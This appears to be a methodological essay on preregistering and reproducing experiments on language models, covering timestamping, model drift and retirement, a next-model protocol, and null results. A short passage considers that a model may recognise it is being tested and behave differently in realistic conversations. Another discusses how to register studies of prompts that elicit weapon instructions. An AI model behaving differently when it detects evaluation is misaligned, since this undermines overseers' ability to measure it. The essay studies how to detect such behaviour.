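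A sceptic needs evidence that the data did not exist when the registry dated the plan. Running the experiment on a model released after that date would provide it. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, instead used a public source of random numbers for this purpose.

The experiment tested whether two models turn a psychological theory into more similar programs when they receive it as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with an RFC 3161 stamp and commitments from three OpenTimestamps calendars. The design had 16 pairs of slots, with one slot in each pair to receive the instructions and the other the prose. The plan specified that a future value from the Randomness Beacon would decide which slot got which. The Beacon, a service of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,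 publishes a signed random number every minute. Sixteen bits of the specified value picked one of 65,536 possible arrangements, and Panossian then sent the 320 requests.

Panossian says that this lets readers establish the order of design and data without trusting the authors, which is nearly true. Nobody could have known the arrangement in advance, but an experimenter could have sent every slot in both formats beforehand, using 640 requests instead of 320, and kept the half that the random number later selected. Nothing suggests that Panossian did this, and the outcome makes it unlikely. The study failed 89 of its own 108 criteria, and someone who already knew the results would hardly have chosen those criteria.

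In the expert experiment, a beacon number could select the 200 questions from a deposited list of several thousand. The experimenter could then not fill the test with questions that had happened to produce the effect, but might still know from an earlier run that the expert sentence works.

The provider's logs could help to rule out an earlier run. For each request, Panossian also retrieved the provider's record of what it had received. An experimenter could also publish the account's full usage history from the day the model came out, so readers could see whether 6,000 similar requests preceded the plan. A dishonest experimenter could still open a second account or edit the downloaded file, and running an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no outside log. A receipt signed by the provider, with the time and a hash of the request, would be more convincing, though it wouldn't reveal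 a second account.

Outside review helps show that an experiment had not been run before its plan was registered, because reviewers of a registered report usually ask for design changes that a finished experiment can't include. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that "preregistration" can mean either an entry that reviewers have approved or one that nobody has read. Most independent experimenters will produce the unread kind. They could get some of the benefit of review by asking a colleague to write the final questions and withhold them until the registry has dated the plan, but readers would then have to trust the colleague as well as the experimenter. Disclosing pilot runs takes even less effort, but relies entirely on the experimenter's honesty.

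### Many sealed plans, one revealed

An experimenter can cheat without falsifying a date or running anything early. For example, they could deposit 20 private plans, each for a different test of an effect that doesn't exist, and carry them all out. They would have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. They could then release the plan for that test and not mention the others. The released plan would be detailed and correctly dated, and the experimenter would have followed it exactly.

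The trick is even easier with forecasts. Someone can publish eleven salted hashes, one for each whole number from 0 to 10, then reveal only the one that matches the result and appear to have predicted it.

The OSF's main safeguard is that every embargo ends within four years, when the entry becomes public. Even a withdrawn entry still shows its title and authors, so anyone who looked could eventually find the other 19 plans. AsPredicted sets no such deadline. It requires all authors to approve an entry, which makes secret duplicates harder for a team, since every member would know about them, but doesn't stop a person working alone. Timestamping services have no safeguard. One OpenTimestamps root can cover thousands of hashes, and nobody can tell how many came from the same person.

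A plan that was public from the start is much harder to abuse in this way, because readers can look for the experimenter's other plans. An experimenter who needs privacy can number their plans and include in each one the hash of the plan before it. A reader who is shown plan 7 can then ask for the previous six. This doesn't rule out a second, secret series, but it makes it hard to drop a plan from the middle of the numbered series the reader has been shown.

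Reporting the whole series also helps. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses* lists the criteria and verdicts for all 17 stages. It also mentions exploratory pilots on other sets of claims, which had their own pre-registrations and which readers would otherwise not have known about.

### Three studies and their proofs

Three studies from 2026 show how much the evidence behind the word "preregistered" can vary.

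In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four studies, starting with a language model tuned on the biology of ageing. A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as the prompt, the token limit and the rule for reading its answers. Automated searches for better harnesses often lead to large reported gains, and Xu and Chen asked where those gains come from.

They recorded the dates of their first three plans only in a private repository. They have since published the plans with their hashes, and they state that readers can confirm that each published copy matches its hash, but not when the plan was frozen.

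They registered the fourth study on the OSF, which dated the entry at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. Four minutes later they committed the same plan to their own repository. They set an embargo until July 2027 but lifted it early, when they posted the paper.

The fourth study's 60 searches took 53.2 hours on one graphics card, and its replication stage took another 3.2. A secret rehearsal was possible, but it would have taken more than two days on the same hardware. The plan also named a particular rented machine that never became free, so Xu and Chen had to use a clause that allowed one change of hardware. This detail supports the stated order, because someone writing the plan afterwards would more naturally have named the machine they had used.

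They missed one step that would have strengthened the proof. In the plan, they promised to commit a hash of the text of every request before the replication calls. They saved the hashes as they went but didn't commit them in time. After an outside review of their analysis, they classed this as a departure from the plan and, under their own rule, labelled every result of the fourth study as descriptive.

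Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked three models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, including one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. For each world, Zhang put the predictions, exact prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in one file, wrote the file's hash in its header, and tagged the commit in git. An automatic check recomputes the hash at every commit and rejects the commit if the file no longer matches. A file can't in practice contain a hash of its full contents, so the calculation presumably leaves out the line with the hash, and a reader repeating it would need to know exactly what was left out.

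Zhang calls this "irreversible" pre-registration. It protects well against unnoticed edits, including accidental ones. But Zhang controls the check, the tags and the history, and the paper gives no independent date for the tag names and hashes it lists. The strength of the proof therefore depends on when the tagged commits reached the public repository. The experiment was also short, at 15 trials of four stages for each world, so it would have been easy to run before registering.

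The headline results for two of the three worlds come from a second locked round. After the first, Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and more trials passed in the second. Zhang reports both rounds and gives the tags for each. The second plan may well have preceded its data, but Zhang had already seen how the models did on the same task with a slightly different prompt.

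*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares how different models represent the same images and texts internally. It marks which tests were preregistered and which were exploratory, and reports results on trained networks that contradict several of its predictions. Readers can use these labels to see which results to treat as confirmatory, but to prove that the plan came before the results, they need a dated plan and someone other than the authors to confirm the date.

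Xu and Chen's fourth study offers the best proof of order of these, because an outside registry dated the plan and the run took days. Panossian's is stronger still, because it also tied the design to a number that did not yet exist. Zhang's tags come next, since anyone can inspect a public history and other people may have copied it early. Xu and Chen's first three studies had only private commits, which are weaker. Local file times, such as those in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses*, come last because they are the easiest to change. This ranking does not measure honesty, since a careful researcher may have kept poor records and a registry entry would not have stopped a careless one from looking at the data first.

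### Being first

Scientists used concealed messages to establish priority long before computers. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a jumble of letters that concealed his observation that Saturn seemed to have three bodies. Kepler rearranged them into a message about two moons of Mars. An anagram is weak proof because the same letters can spell several sentences, and the author could choose between them later. A modern cryptographic hash prevents this because, in practice, the author can't find a second text that produces the same hash.

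From the eighteenth century, the French Academy of Sciences accepted sealed packets and stored them until the author or the academy opened them. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent one about random processes in February 1940 and died that June. The academy opened it in 2000 and found that he had anticipated parts of a theory that Kiyosi Itô later developed independently. Historians now give Doeblin credit, but his packet had no influence on mathematics during the sixty years it stayed sealed.

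A sealed hash has the same weakness. It can protect an experimenter from an accusation of copying, but researchers generally credit whoever published first. Following a common convention, Xu and Chen treat work that appeared before the first version of their preprint as prior and later work as concurrent, regardless of when they froze their plans.

A hash doesn't identify an author. Anyone who has the file can get a timestamp for it, even someone who downloaded it yesterday. A registry account, or a signature made with a key people already associate with the author, connects the document to a person. Even then, a plan establishes priority only for the question and the method, so registering tests of 40 possible behaviours doesn't count as discovering the one that a rival later demonstrates.

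An independent researcher can get credit for a deposit that nobody has reviewed. Xu and Chen cite a study of self-improving coding agents by Tejasvi Singh Tomar, available as a Zenodo deposit, much as they would a journal article. They compare its findings with their own and correct its description of their work. The DOI made the study easy to cite, and its content made it worth discussing. Zenodo doesn't check whether results are right, so a DOI doesn't show that anyone has checked them. Independent researchers would do well to publish their prompts, replies and code too, so that strangers can check the work.

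### Publishing the plan now or later

A public plan gives rivals exact instructions for the experiment, and if it takes only an afternoon, they may finish first. But publishing the plan early also lets readers point out flaws while there is still time to fix them, and helps others avoid repeating the work. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, lists better coordination among the benefits of a registry, but warns that researchers might anchor on one another's plans and all end up pursuing the same approach. For an experiment that takes less than a week, delaying publication of the plan by a few weeks sacrifices very little of these benefits.

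If the 200 questions and their false answers are published online, they may also end up in a later model's training data, and repeating the expert experiment on that model would partly measure its memory of the plan. The snapshot in the original experiment was trained before the plan existed, so the risk there is small unless the model can search the web and find the plan during the test. The experimenter can publish the hypothesis, method and analysis immediately, along with a salted hash of the question list, and release the questions later. Anyone repeating the test on future models would need a second, unpublished list.

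Sometimes an experimenter can't publish the material. The prediction site Manifold let Xu and Chen use its questions on condition that they didn't redistribute the text. They print the hashes of files in their private repository so that people can check any later public release against those hashes.

Hazardous work is harder to register, because a plan to test which prompts make a model give instructions for a weapon would, if it included the prompts, help anyone who wanted those instructions. *Quick thoughts* argues that researchers shouldn't have to publish dangerous results just because they registered the study. It adds that staying silent after registering may also reveal too much, because if researchers publish every harmless result and withhold only successful attacks, others can infer from the silence where to look. The post also raises the concern that leaving such work out of a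 registry would create conspicuous gaps that a novice could fill, but acknowledges that this argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the field.

For a study like this, the public entry could describe the experiment in general terms and include a salted hash of the full plan, while a trusted reviewer holds the plan itself. The experimenter could also promise in advance to post the same brief notice whatever the result, saying that the study is complete and the reviewer has the details. Readers then couldn't infer the result from the lack of published details, but null results would stay hidden too, and other researchers might spend months repeating an attack that doesn't work. If even the study's title would be a useful hint, it may be better to use a private timestamp and give up the public record of the study.

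## Model versions that change or disappear

The model named in a deposited plan may change even though the plan stays fixed. The company that provides the model can assign its name to a newer version, change the service without changing the name, or retire the model before anyone repeats the experiment. Even an unchanged model can answer the same request differently from one minute to the next. A precaution against one of these problems often doesn't protect against the others.

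### Four problems and a current case of each

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model. Google Cloud documents aliases that move to each new stable Gemini model. Users can expect this of a name that contains "latest", but some names that look fixed also move. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026 and pointed its name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, it announced that requests for that model now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A script written in September to test Gemini 3.7 Flash would have kept running without an error, and the experimenter could have reported results for a model they had not tested.

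A provider can also change the system behind a model name without changing the name. The best-known early study of drift, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that the study found measurable shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Those versions had their own dated names, so the study mainly showed what changes an undated alias can hide. Outsiders can no longer repeat the study, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdowns in March 2026 for the first GPT-4 version and October 2026 for the second.

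In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. They inferred 37 changes at 29 of the endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models that hosting companies run for customers. The method works only where the provider reveals token probabilities, and many such endpoints serve open-weight models, so the result doesn't show that closed models change less often.

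The rate of change varied between hosts, from 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes occur at random at those rates, a one-day experiment has less than a 1% chance of being under way when the endpoint changes. If someone repeats the experiment six months later, the chance that the endpoint has changed is between one in three and two in three.

Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

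Retirement is easier to notice, because requests to a retired model usually fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and admits that researchers lose access for comparative studies. Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to make old models public again "at some point". OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Researchers may not be able to rely on the six months, because in October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seem to qualify for six.

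Models can change or disappear soon after a study tests them. Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest released on 27 May 2026. By early December, developers had withdrawn at least seven from their own services or redirected their names. OpenAI had scheduled what appear to be the four GPT "Chat" models for shutdown in July and August, Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google had redirected Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to be retired in January 2027. Other companies' cloud platforms may keep a model for longer, since Anthropic lets some partners set their own retirement dates.

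A model can also stay online but become unavailable to new users. Since September 2026, Google has limited Gemini 2.5 to people who had used it before, so the original experimenter may be able to repeat a test that a sceptic can't.

Finally, outputs can vary even when the model and prompt stay the same. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picks one. Over two weeks in August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities before any random picking, and these still fluctuated. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token, so these fluctuations rarely matter, but they can change the answer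 when two tokens are nearly tied.

Experimenters are also losing control of sampling settings. Google deprecated temperature and two related settings in July 2026, and Anthropic removed them from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. Under older versions of the interface, Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 on return an error if the temperature is set to anything other than the default. Yet Thomas and colleagues report results for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at temperatures of zero and two. They sent their requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. If Anthropic's rule already applied that spring, the gateway must have dropped or altered the setting, and the "high temperature" results for those two models may not have involved a high temperature. An accurate plan for such a model would state that the script will send no sampling settings.

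| Problem | Current case | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The name moves to a new model | Google sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | The identifier returned with each reply, and the provider's change log |
| The service changes behind the same name | 37 suspected changes in four months of monitoring | Fixed control prompts |
| The provider retires the model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 | The provider's deprecation notices |
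| Answers vary at fixed settings | GPT-4.1's probabilities for the prompt "x" | Repeating identical requests |

### Pinning, logging and interleaving

The experimenter should name a fixed snapshot in the plan and avoid preview models if a stable version will do. A model's name doesn't always show whether the version is fixed. The names of Anthropic's older snapshots end in a date, but newer names such as claude-opus-5-5 don't, so the experimenter has to check the provider's documentation.

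Most interfaces return a model identifier with every reply. A script can compare it with the identifier in the plan and stop at the first mismatch. This detects when requests are redirected to another model if the provider reports the new identifier, but it can't detect changes to a model whose identifier stays the same.

The script should also save every request and reply in full, with the settings, the returned identifier and the time. Vaccaro encourages this for commercial models in particular. Once the company retires a model, outsiders can't try new prompts on it and have only the log to work from. If the experimenter has published everything, as Zhang did with the prompts, responses and verdicts of the physics study, they can still rescore the replies, question the exclusions or try a different statistical test.

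To detect silent changes, the experimenter can send a fixed set of control prompts before and after the main run and compare the answers. The control prompts need no connection with the hypothesis. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method uses only the letter "x" and the probabilities for one token of output. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ on the two occasions, and $n$ tokens appear in all, the measure of change is

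$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

A permutation test then shuffles the replies between the two occasions many times and counts how often $S$ is at least as large as the observed value. In tests on small open-weight models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 and $332 for the two methods it was compared with. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter return these probabilities.

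Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It uses what they call border inputs, prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the model scores token A higher than token B by $d$, and only these two are in contention. At temperature $T$, it picks A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

If $d$ is zero, the model picks each token half the time. Suppose a small update to the model raises $d$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, which a few dozen replies can reveal. A prompt for which $d$ was already 1 is useless for detecting the update at that lower temperature, because the model picks A practically every time both before and after.

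To find border inputs, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Chauvin and colleagues demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints, but it depends on a low temperature, which users increasingly can't set on newer models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes another way to monitor endpoints, which is to send one standard set of ordinary prompts repeatedly and measure how far the distribution of answers has moved.

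For the expert experiment, the experimenter could set aside 40 questions and send each one ten times at the start and ten times at the end, always in the control wording. If the model gives the false answer 20% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the change is about two percentage points. The check would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5.6 points and would often miss a smaller one, so passing it is weak evidence that nothing changed. It would also miss a temporary fault mid-run, so it makes sense to spread some control prompts through the run. The experimenter has to state in the plan what happens if the check fails, for example that they will report the results but give no verdict.

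The expert experiment already mixes control and expert prompts over time, which protects the comparison even if nobody notices a model update. If the experimenter ran all the control prompts on Monday and all the expert prompts on Tuesday, an overnight update that raised agreement by five points in both conditions would look like a five-point effect of expertise. Mixing doesn't help if the update changes the effect of expertise. An effect of six points on Monday and zero on Tuesday would average three points, which is wrong for both versions.

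An open-weight model is worth including as a lasting reference. It can't replace the commercial model, but it lets later experimenters check their own setup. If they repeat the study and get the original result on the open-weight model but not on the commercial one, the cause is probably the commercial model, not their script. The original experimenter has to keep the weights file and run it themselves, or at least record which host ran it. A hosted copy is a poor reference because many of the changes Chauvin and colleagues suspected involved hosted open-weight models.

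The plan also needs to say what happens if the provider withdraws the model during the run. Before starting, a script can check whether OpenAI's interface lists a shutdown date for the model. For the expert experiment, the clause could read: "We take the questions in random order and send all the prompts for one question before starting the next. If the provider withdraws the snapshot after at least 165 questions, we analyse the completed ones. If that happens earlier, we publish the data and give no verdict. We won't finish the run on a successor, because that would need a new plan." The experiment needs 165 questions if the correlation between the two conditions is 0.8. The random order makes the completed questions a fair sample of the list.

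### Registering a test for the next model

Thomas and colleagues make use of the constant arrival of new models. An experimenter can search a public model for a favourable result before registering, but not a model that nobody has released. The protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and scoring rule on current models.
2. Register all of it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
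3. Wait for the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on it and report the result.

A stranger must be able to use the rule in step 2 to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming model families and adding thresholds that anyone can check, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The rule should also cover model families that don't exist yet.

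Their rule admitted mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that came out after the registration and appeared on OpenRouter. It excluded small versions (labelled mini, lite, nano or small) and models specialized for purposes such as coding or images. If two models came out together, the one listed first would count, and a model with more than 50% invalid answers would be replaced by the next. Most of these criteria are easy to apply, but "mid-tier" is not, since they counted Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as eligible and a reader might reasonably place Opus in Anthropic's top tier.

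They first applied 11 configurations to 14 existing models, using the tasks on peer reviews and food diaries. They registered the procedure on 25 March 2026. xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later, and it became the confirmatory model. They tested five more releases as follow-ups, bringing the total to 20 models.

A configuration counted as a "hack" of a model if it produced a false effect, meaning the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later diary day at least 53% of the time. The protocol blocked a hack if the same configuration failed to reach that threshold on the next model with usable answers. It blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 on the diet task (73%). In the registered run, it blocked six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model.

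Under a rule that accepts the next model from any of the four companies, someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5. The longest gap between releases was seven weeks, over the winter holidays. If the rule accepted models from only one company, the mean wait would have been between four weeks (Anthropic) and seven (xAI).

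### How much of the blocking is noise

Blocking 73% of hacks is consistent with chance. A model that answers by coin toss reaches the 53% threshold on the diet task in 31% of runs, so a configuration that "hacked" one such model would fail on the next 69% of the time, even if the configuration had no influence on either. The observed 73% has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 84%, which includes 69%.

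This happened largely because Thomas and colleagues set a low threshold so that small manufactured shifts would count. The two configurations that reached the conventional 59% scored 51% and 53% on the next model. The protocol would have blocked both at that higher threshold, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

In the review task, 74% of hacks on one model failed to carry over to the next. Across all models and configurations, 23 of 197 valid results (12%) counted as hacks, so about 88% of hacks would have failed to carry over if results on one model were unrelated to results on the next. Hacks on this task therefore carried over about twice as often as expected by chance. For example, sending reviews in batches of ten led Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then Claude Opus 4.6, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make false accusations.

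In a few cases in the review task, the protocol clearly did something that a rerun on the same model probably couldn't. With batches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 11 to 13 of 100 reviews, which looks like a real quirk of that model. The next models with usable answers mislabelled none. Repeating the batched prompt on Sonnet 4.6 would probably have confirmed the error.

The registered run is too small to add much evidence. Six of its seven hacks came from the diet task, where the protocol blocked five. If each of those six had a 69% chance of failing without the protocol, at least five would fail about 40% of the time. All seven hacks also involved the same new model, so they are closer to one trial than to seven.

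All seven cases came from GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released shortly before the registration. This was a small departure from the plan, because the model wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and write that it has no bearing on the confirmatory analysis. It has some bearing, since GPT 5.4 supplied every case, but it didn't make the result look better. GPT 5.3 Chat, the last model before it in their results, had five hacks, and Grok 4.20 would have blocked all of them.

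They also tested whether a researcher could get around the protocol by choosing which configuration to register. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false effects when the researcher picked the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. With only one company's models eligible, it blocked at least 50%. Some of these figures come from very small groups, and the noise that inflates the main diet figure affects them too. In a separate check, they added real differences to the diet data. Testing on the next model detected these differences about as often as measuring the same model a second time, so the protocol doesn't seem to block false effects at the expense of real ones.

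### What the protocol secures anyway

The strongest argument for the protocol, which doesn't depend on the blocking rate, is that the model's release date is outside evidence that the experimenter registered the plan before the data existed. Unless they had early access to the model, they could not have run the test first, and they get one attempt with one configuration. If there is no real effect and the final analysis is a proper test at the 5% level, their risk of a false positive is 5%, however much they searched on older models.

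Waiting for a newer model without registering wouldn't achieve this. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that counted as a hack, and someone free to try different configurations would have found it.

An experimenter could still register many plans in private and reveal only the one that works. If each plan has a 31% chance of working by luck, there is an 84% chance that at least one of five will work. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate entries, but this wouldn't stop someone who spread the plans over several sites.

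### When the model is the subject

In both of Thomas and colleagues' tasks, the model is a measuring tool. A human either wrote a 2020 peer review or didn't, regardless of which model is used to check. If one model labels some reviews as AI-written and the next labels none, at least one of them is wrong, and the finding should be rejected.

A behavioural experiment on the model itself is different, because a result can be correct for one version and not hold for the next. Suppose the expert sentence raises agreement by eight points on one snapshot and has no effect on the next release. The first result might have been a fluke, but the company may also have trained the new model to resist such claims. In that case both results are correct and the change is an interesting finding, yet the protocol would count it as a failure to carry over. The problem is worse when the next eligible model comes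 from another company. A test developed on GPT 5.4 and confirmed on Grok 4.20 provides almost no evidence about whether GPT 5.4 does what the experimenter claimed.

One way around this is to register two tests on fresh questions, one on the old snapshot and one on the next release from the same family. If the effect appears on both, the finding is not specific to one version. If it appears only on the old snapshot, the original finding stands, and the models may differ. If it appears on neither, the original result was probably a fluke or depended on the first set of questions. The test on the old snapshot has the usual weakness that the experimenter could have run it before registering it, although drawing the questions with a public random number would make this harder.

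To claim that two models differ, the experimenter has to test the difference. An effect of six points in one model with a standard error of two is statistically significant, and an effect of three points in another with the same standard error isn't. But the gap between them is three points with a standard error of 2.8, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

The next-model protocol suits a behavioural claim that covers future models. If language models defer to claimed experts, the next one should too, and the result would count against the claim if it didn't. However, that result would come from only one model, and a tendency that holds for most models will have exceptions.

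### Wording the claim

An experiment on one model snapshot supports a past-tense claim about that snapshot, with the dates of testing. A broader claim requires testing more models and stating the rule for choosing them. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Scope | What to test | A claim the data could support |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | That snapshot | "Between 2 and 6 November 2026, this snapshot gave the user's false answer six points more often when the user claimed expertise." |
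| A model family | Every available version, or a sample drawn by a registered rule | "The expert sentence raised agreement in five of the six versions of this family available in November 2026." |
| Models in general | Models from many developers, chosen by a registered rule | "Across 12 models from eight developers, agreement rose by four points on average, with results from −1 to 9." |

Results from a few models support weaker generalizations than people tend to think. If an experimenter draws $n$ models at random and all of them show an effect, the lower 95% confidence limit on the share of models that would show it is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 55% for five models and 74% for ten. Five successes out of five therefore support little more than the claim that over half of models would show the effect. Models from one company share training data and methods, so five of them provide less evidence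 than five drawn at random. As with prompts, the experimenter has to name all the models beforehand and report the results for every one.

An alias is the right thing to test when a study is about what a service's users are getting and the service follows the latest version. A pinned snapshot may no longer be the version those users get. The claim should then specify the service and the test dates, and list the model identifiers returned.

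### Repeating the test on each new release

A result about one snapshot may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. The experimenter can therefore register a standing plan that applies the same test to each new model. The form that Thomas and colleagues adapted from AsPredicted has room for this under its last question, where they ask for follow-up models and a rule for retired ones. A standing plan for the expert experiment might read:

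"We will test every general-purpose text model that this developer releases to the public before 31 December 2027. Within 14 days of each release, we will draw 200 unused questions from a sealed list and run all three conditions without sending any sampling settings. We will run the same questions on our own copy of the open-weight reference model. We will publish the difference and its 95% interval within 30 days, whatever they are. If a model refuses the format or the developer withdraws it before we finish, we will report that instead."

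The plan uses default settings because a temperature setting that works with one model may cause an error with the next. It draws new questions each time because the developer receives every question the script sends and could train on it. The reference model's results show whether answers to one set of questions were easier to sway than answers to another. The fixed end date prevents the experimenter from stopping after a convenient result.

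Repeated tests also produce false positives. The 20 models in Thomas and colleagues' study came out within ten months. Even if expertise affected none of them, testing each one would produce about one significant result by chance, and an experimenter who announced "the first model to defer to experts" would be reporting noise. The plan above avoids this by reporting estimates without verdicts. An experimenter who wants a verdict can register a single test of the average or the trend across all releases, or correct for the number of models.

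When a company announces that it will retire a model, the experimenter should run the old snapshot and its successor on the same questions before the shutdown date. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is plenty of time for a test that takes an afternoon. Without this comparison, any difference between the old and new results might come from changes in the questions, the script or the service rather than the model, and nobody will be able to rerun the old snapshot to check.

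## What null results are worth and how they get published

Suppose the expert experiment finds that the model gives the user's false answer about as often with the expert sentence as without it. This could mean that claiming expertise hardly matters, but at least five other explanations fit the same result, and a confidence interval can rule out only one of them.

### Six explanations for a null

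| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The effect is too small to matter | The confidence interval lies inside the margin, and nothing else in this table fits |
| The experiment was too small | The interval extends beyond the margin |
| The outcome had no room to move (a ceiling or floor) | The control rate is close to 0% or 100% |
| The manipulation failed | The logged requests lack the intended text, or have it in the wrong place |
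| The prompts were too weak to bring out the behaviour (weak elicitation) | A better prompt produces it |
| The model recognised the test | The behaviour appears when the same request is part of a realistic conversation |

An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated margin, can give a misleading result when the control rate is too low for the effect to show. Suppose the expert sentence multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.33, which would raise a control rate of 20% to 25%. On questions where the control rate is only 0.5%, the same influence would raise it to 0.67%. The experimenter would measure a difference of 0.17 points, with a narrow interval well inside a three-point margin, and wrongly conclude that expertise doesn't matter. To guard against this, the plan's pilot rule has the experimenter switch to harder questions if the model gives the false answer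 in fewer than 1% of replies.

A positive control, an extra condition that should produce an effect if the experiment works, catches several of these problems at once. The expert experiment could use Seo and colleagues' wording that presents the false answer as one shared by the user and the model, which lowered accuracy by 29 points in their study. If that wording raises agreement by 20 points and the expert sentence has no effect, the model's answers to these questions can change and the scoring rule can detect agreement. If neither has any effect, something is probably wrong with the experiment. A positive control can't show that the script sent the expert sentence correctly, so the experimenter should also read a few complete requests from each condition.

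Weak elicitation matters most when a tester claims that a model can't or won't do something. One prompt gives little basis for that claim. The tester can keep improving the prompt on practice questions until further effort stops helping, and report how much effort that took. In the expert experiment, a more persuasive claim of expertise would test a different hypothesis, so it makes more sense to draw a conclusion only about the sentence in the plan.

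The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model may have recognised the test. A short quiz question with a wrong suggestion looks like a test, and a model might resist the suggestion there but give way in an ordinary conversation. The experimenter can put the same question, expert claim and false answer into a longer, realistic exchange and compare the results. If the model also recognises the realistic version as a test, the two results will match and the comparison will miss the problem. The experimenter can also ask the model afterwards whether it took the exchange for a test. Some models may say yes to almost anything, so the experimenter needs to ask the same question about genuine conversations.

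### Praise, threats and a high baseline

The study that introduced "EmotionPrompt", a technique for adding emotional language to prompts, reported accuracy gains of 8% to 115%. Joshi and colleagues tested emotional language on five models from 2026, using 28,000 requests with questions from four reasoning benchmarks. They gave 12,000 requests a positive framing such as praise, 12,000 a negative framing such as a threat, and 4,000 a neutral framing. Accuracy under praise and under threats differed by only 0.04 percentage points, and the interval excluded differences of more than about half a point.

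The experiment was large enough, but the models answered 88.9% of the neutral prompts correctly, so a ceiling effect may explain the null result. The largest possible relative improvement was 12.5%, and even an 8% improvement would have meant correcting nearly two-thirds of the errors. The study is therefore good evidence that emotional language doesn't help on questions that current models usually get right, but weaker evidence about hard questions. The original figures were also weak, since they came from only 13 to 20 items.

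The ceiling matters less for the comparison between praise and threats, because both theories Joshi and colleagues were testing predict losses, and accuracy had plenty of room to fall. The theories were that praise makes models sycophantic and less accurate, and that threats impair them as stress impairs people. An influence strong enough to lower accuracy from 50% to 45% would lower it from 88.9% to 86.8%, a drop five times as large as the upper end of their interval. Even if four-fifths of the questions were too easy for any prompt to change the answer, a five-point difference on the rest would appear as one point overall, which is still outside the interval.

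They could check further by comparing praise with threats only on the questions that some models got right and others got wrong under the neutral prompt. This comparison is fair because neither framing was used to select the questions. Comparing either framing with the same neutral replies would be biased, because some questions would have entered the set only through lucky or unlucky neutral answers.

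Other researchers have designed their tests to avoid some of these problems. A Wharton team tested threats on harder questions, including a set on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%. One of their nine prompts was a fake email saying the model would be shut down unless it got the answer right in all 100 trials. For *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o write one-sentence emotional remarks and told it not to change the question's facts or difficulty, so that only the emotion would vary. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* reports that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, which fits the small losses Joshi and colleagues saw under both framings.

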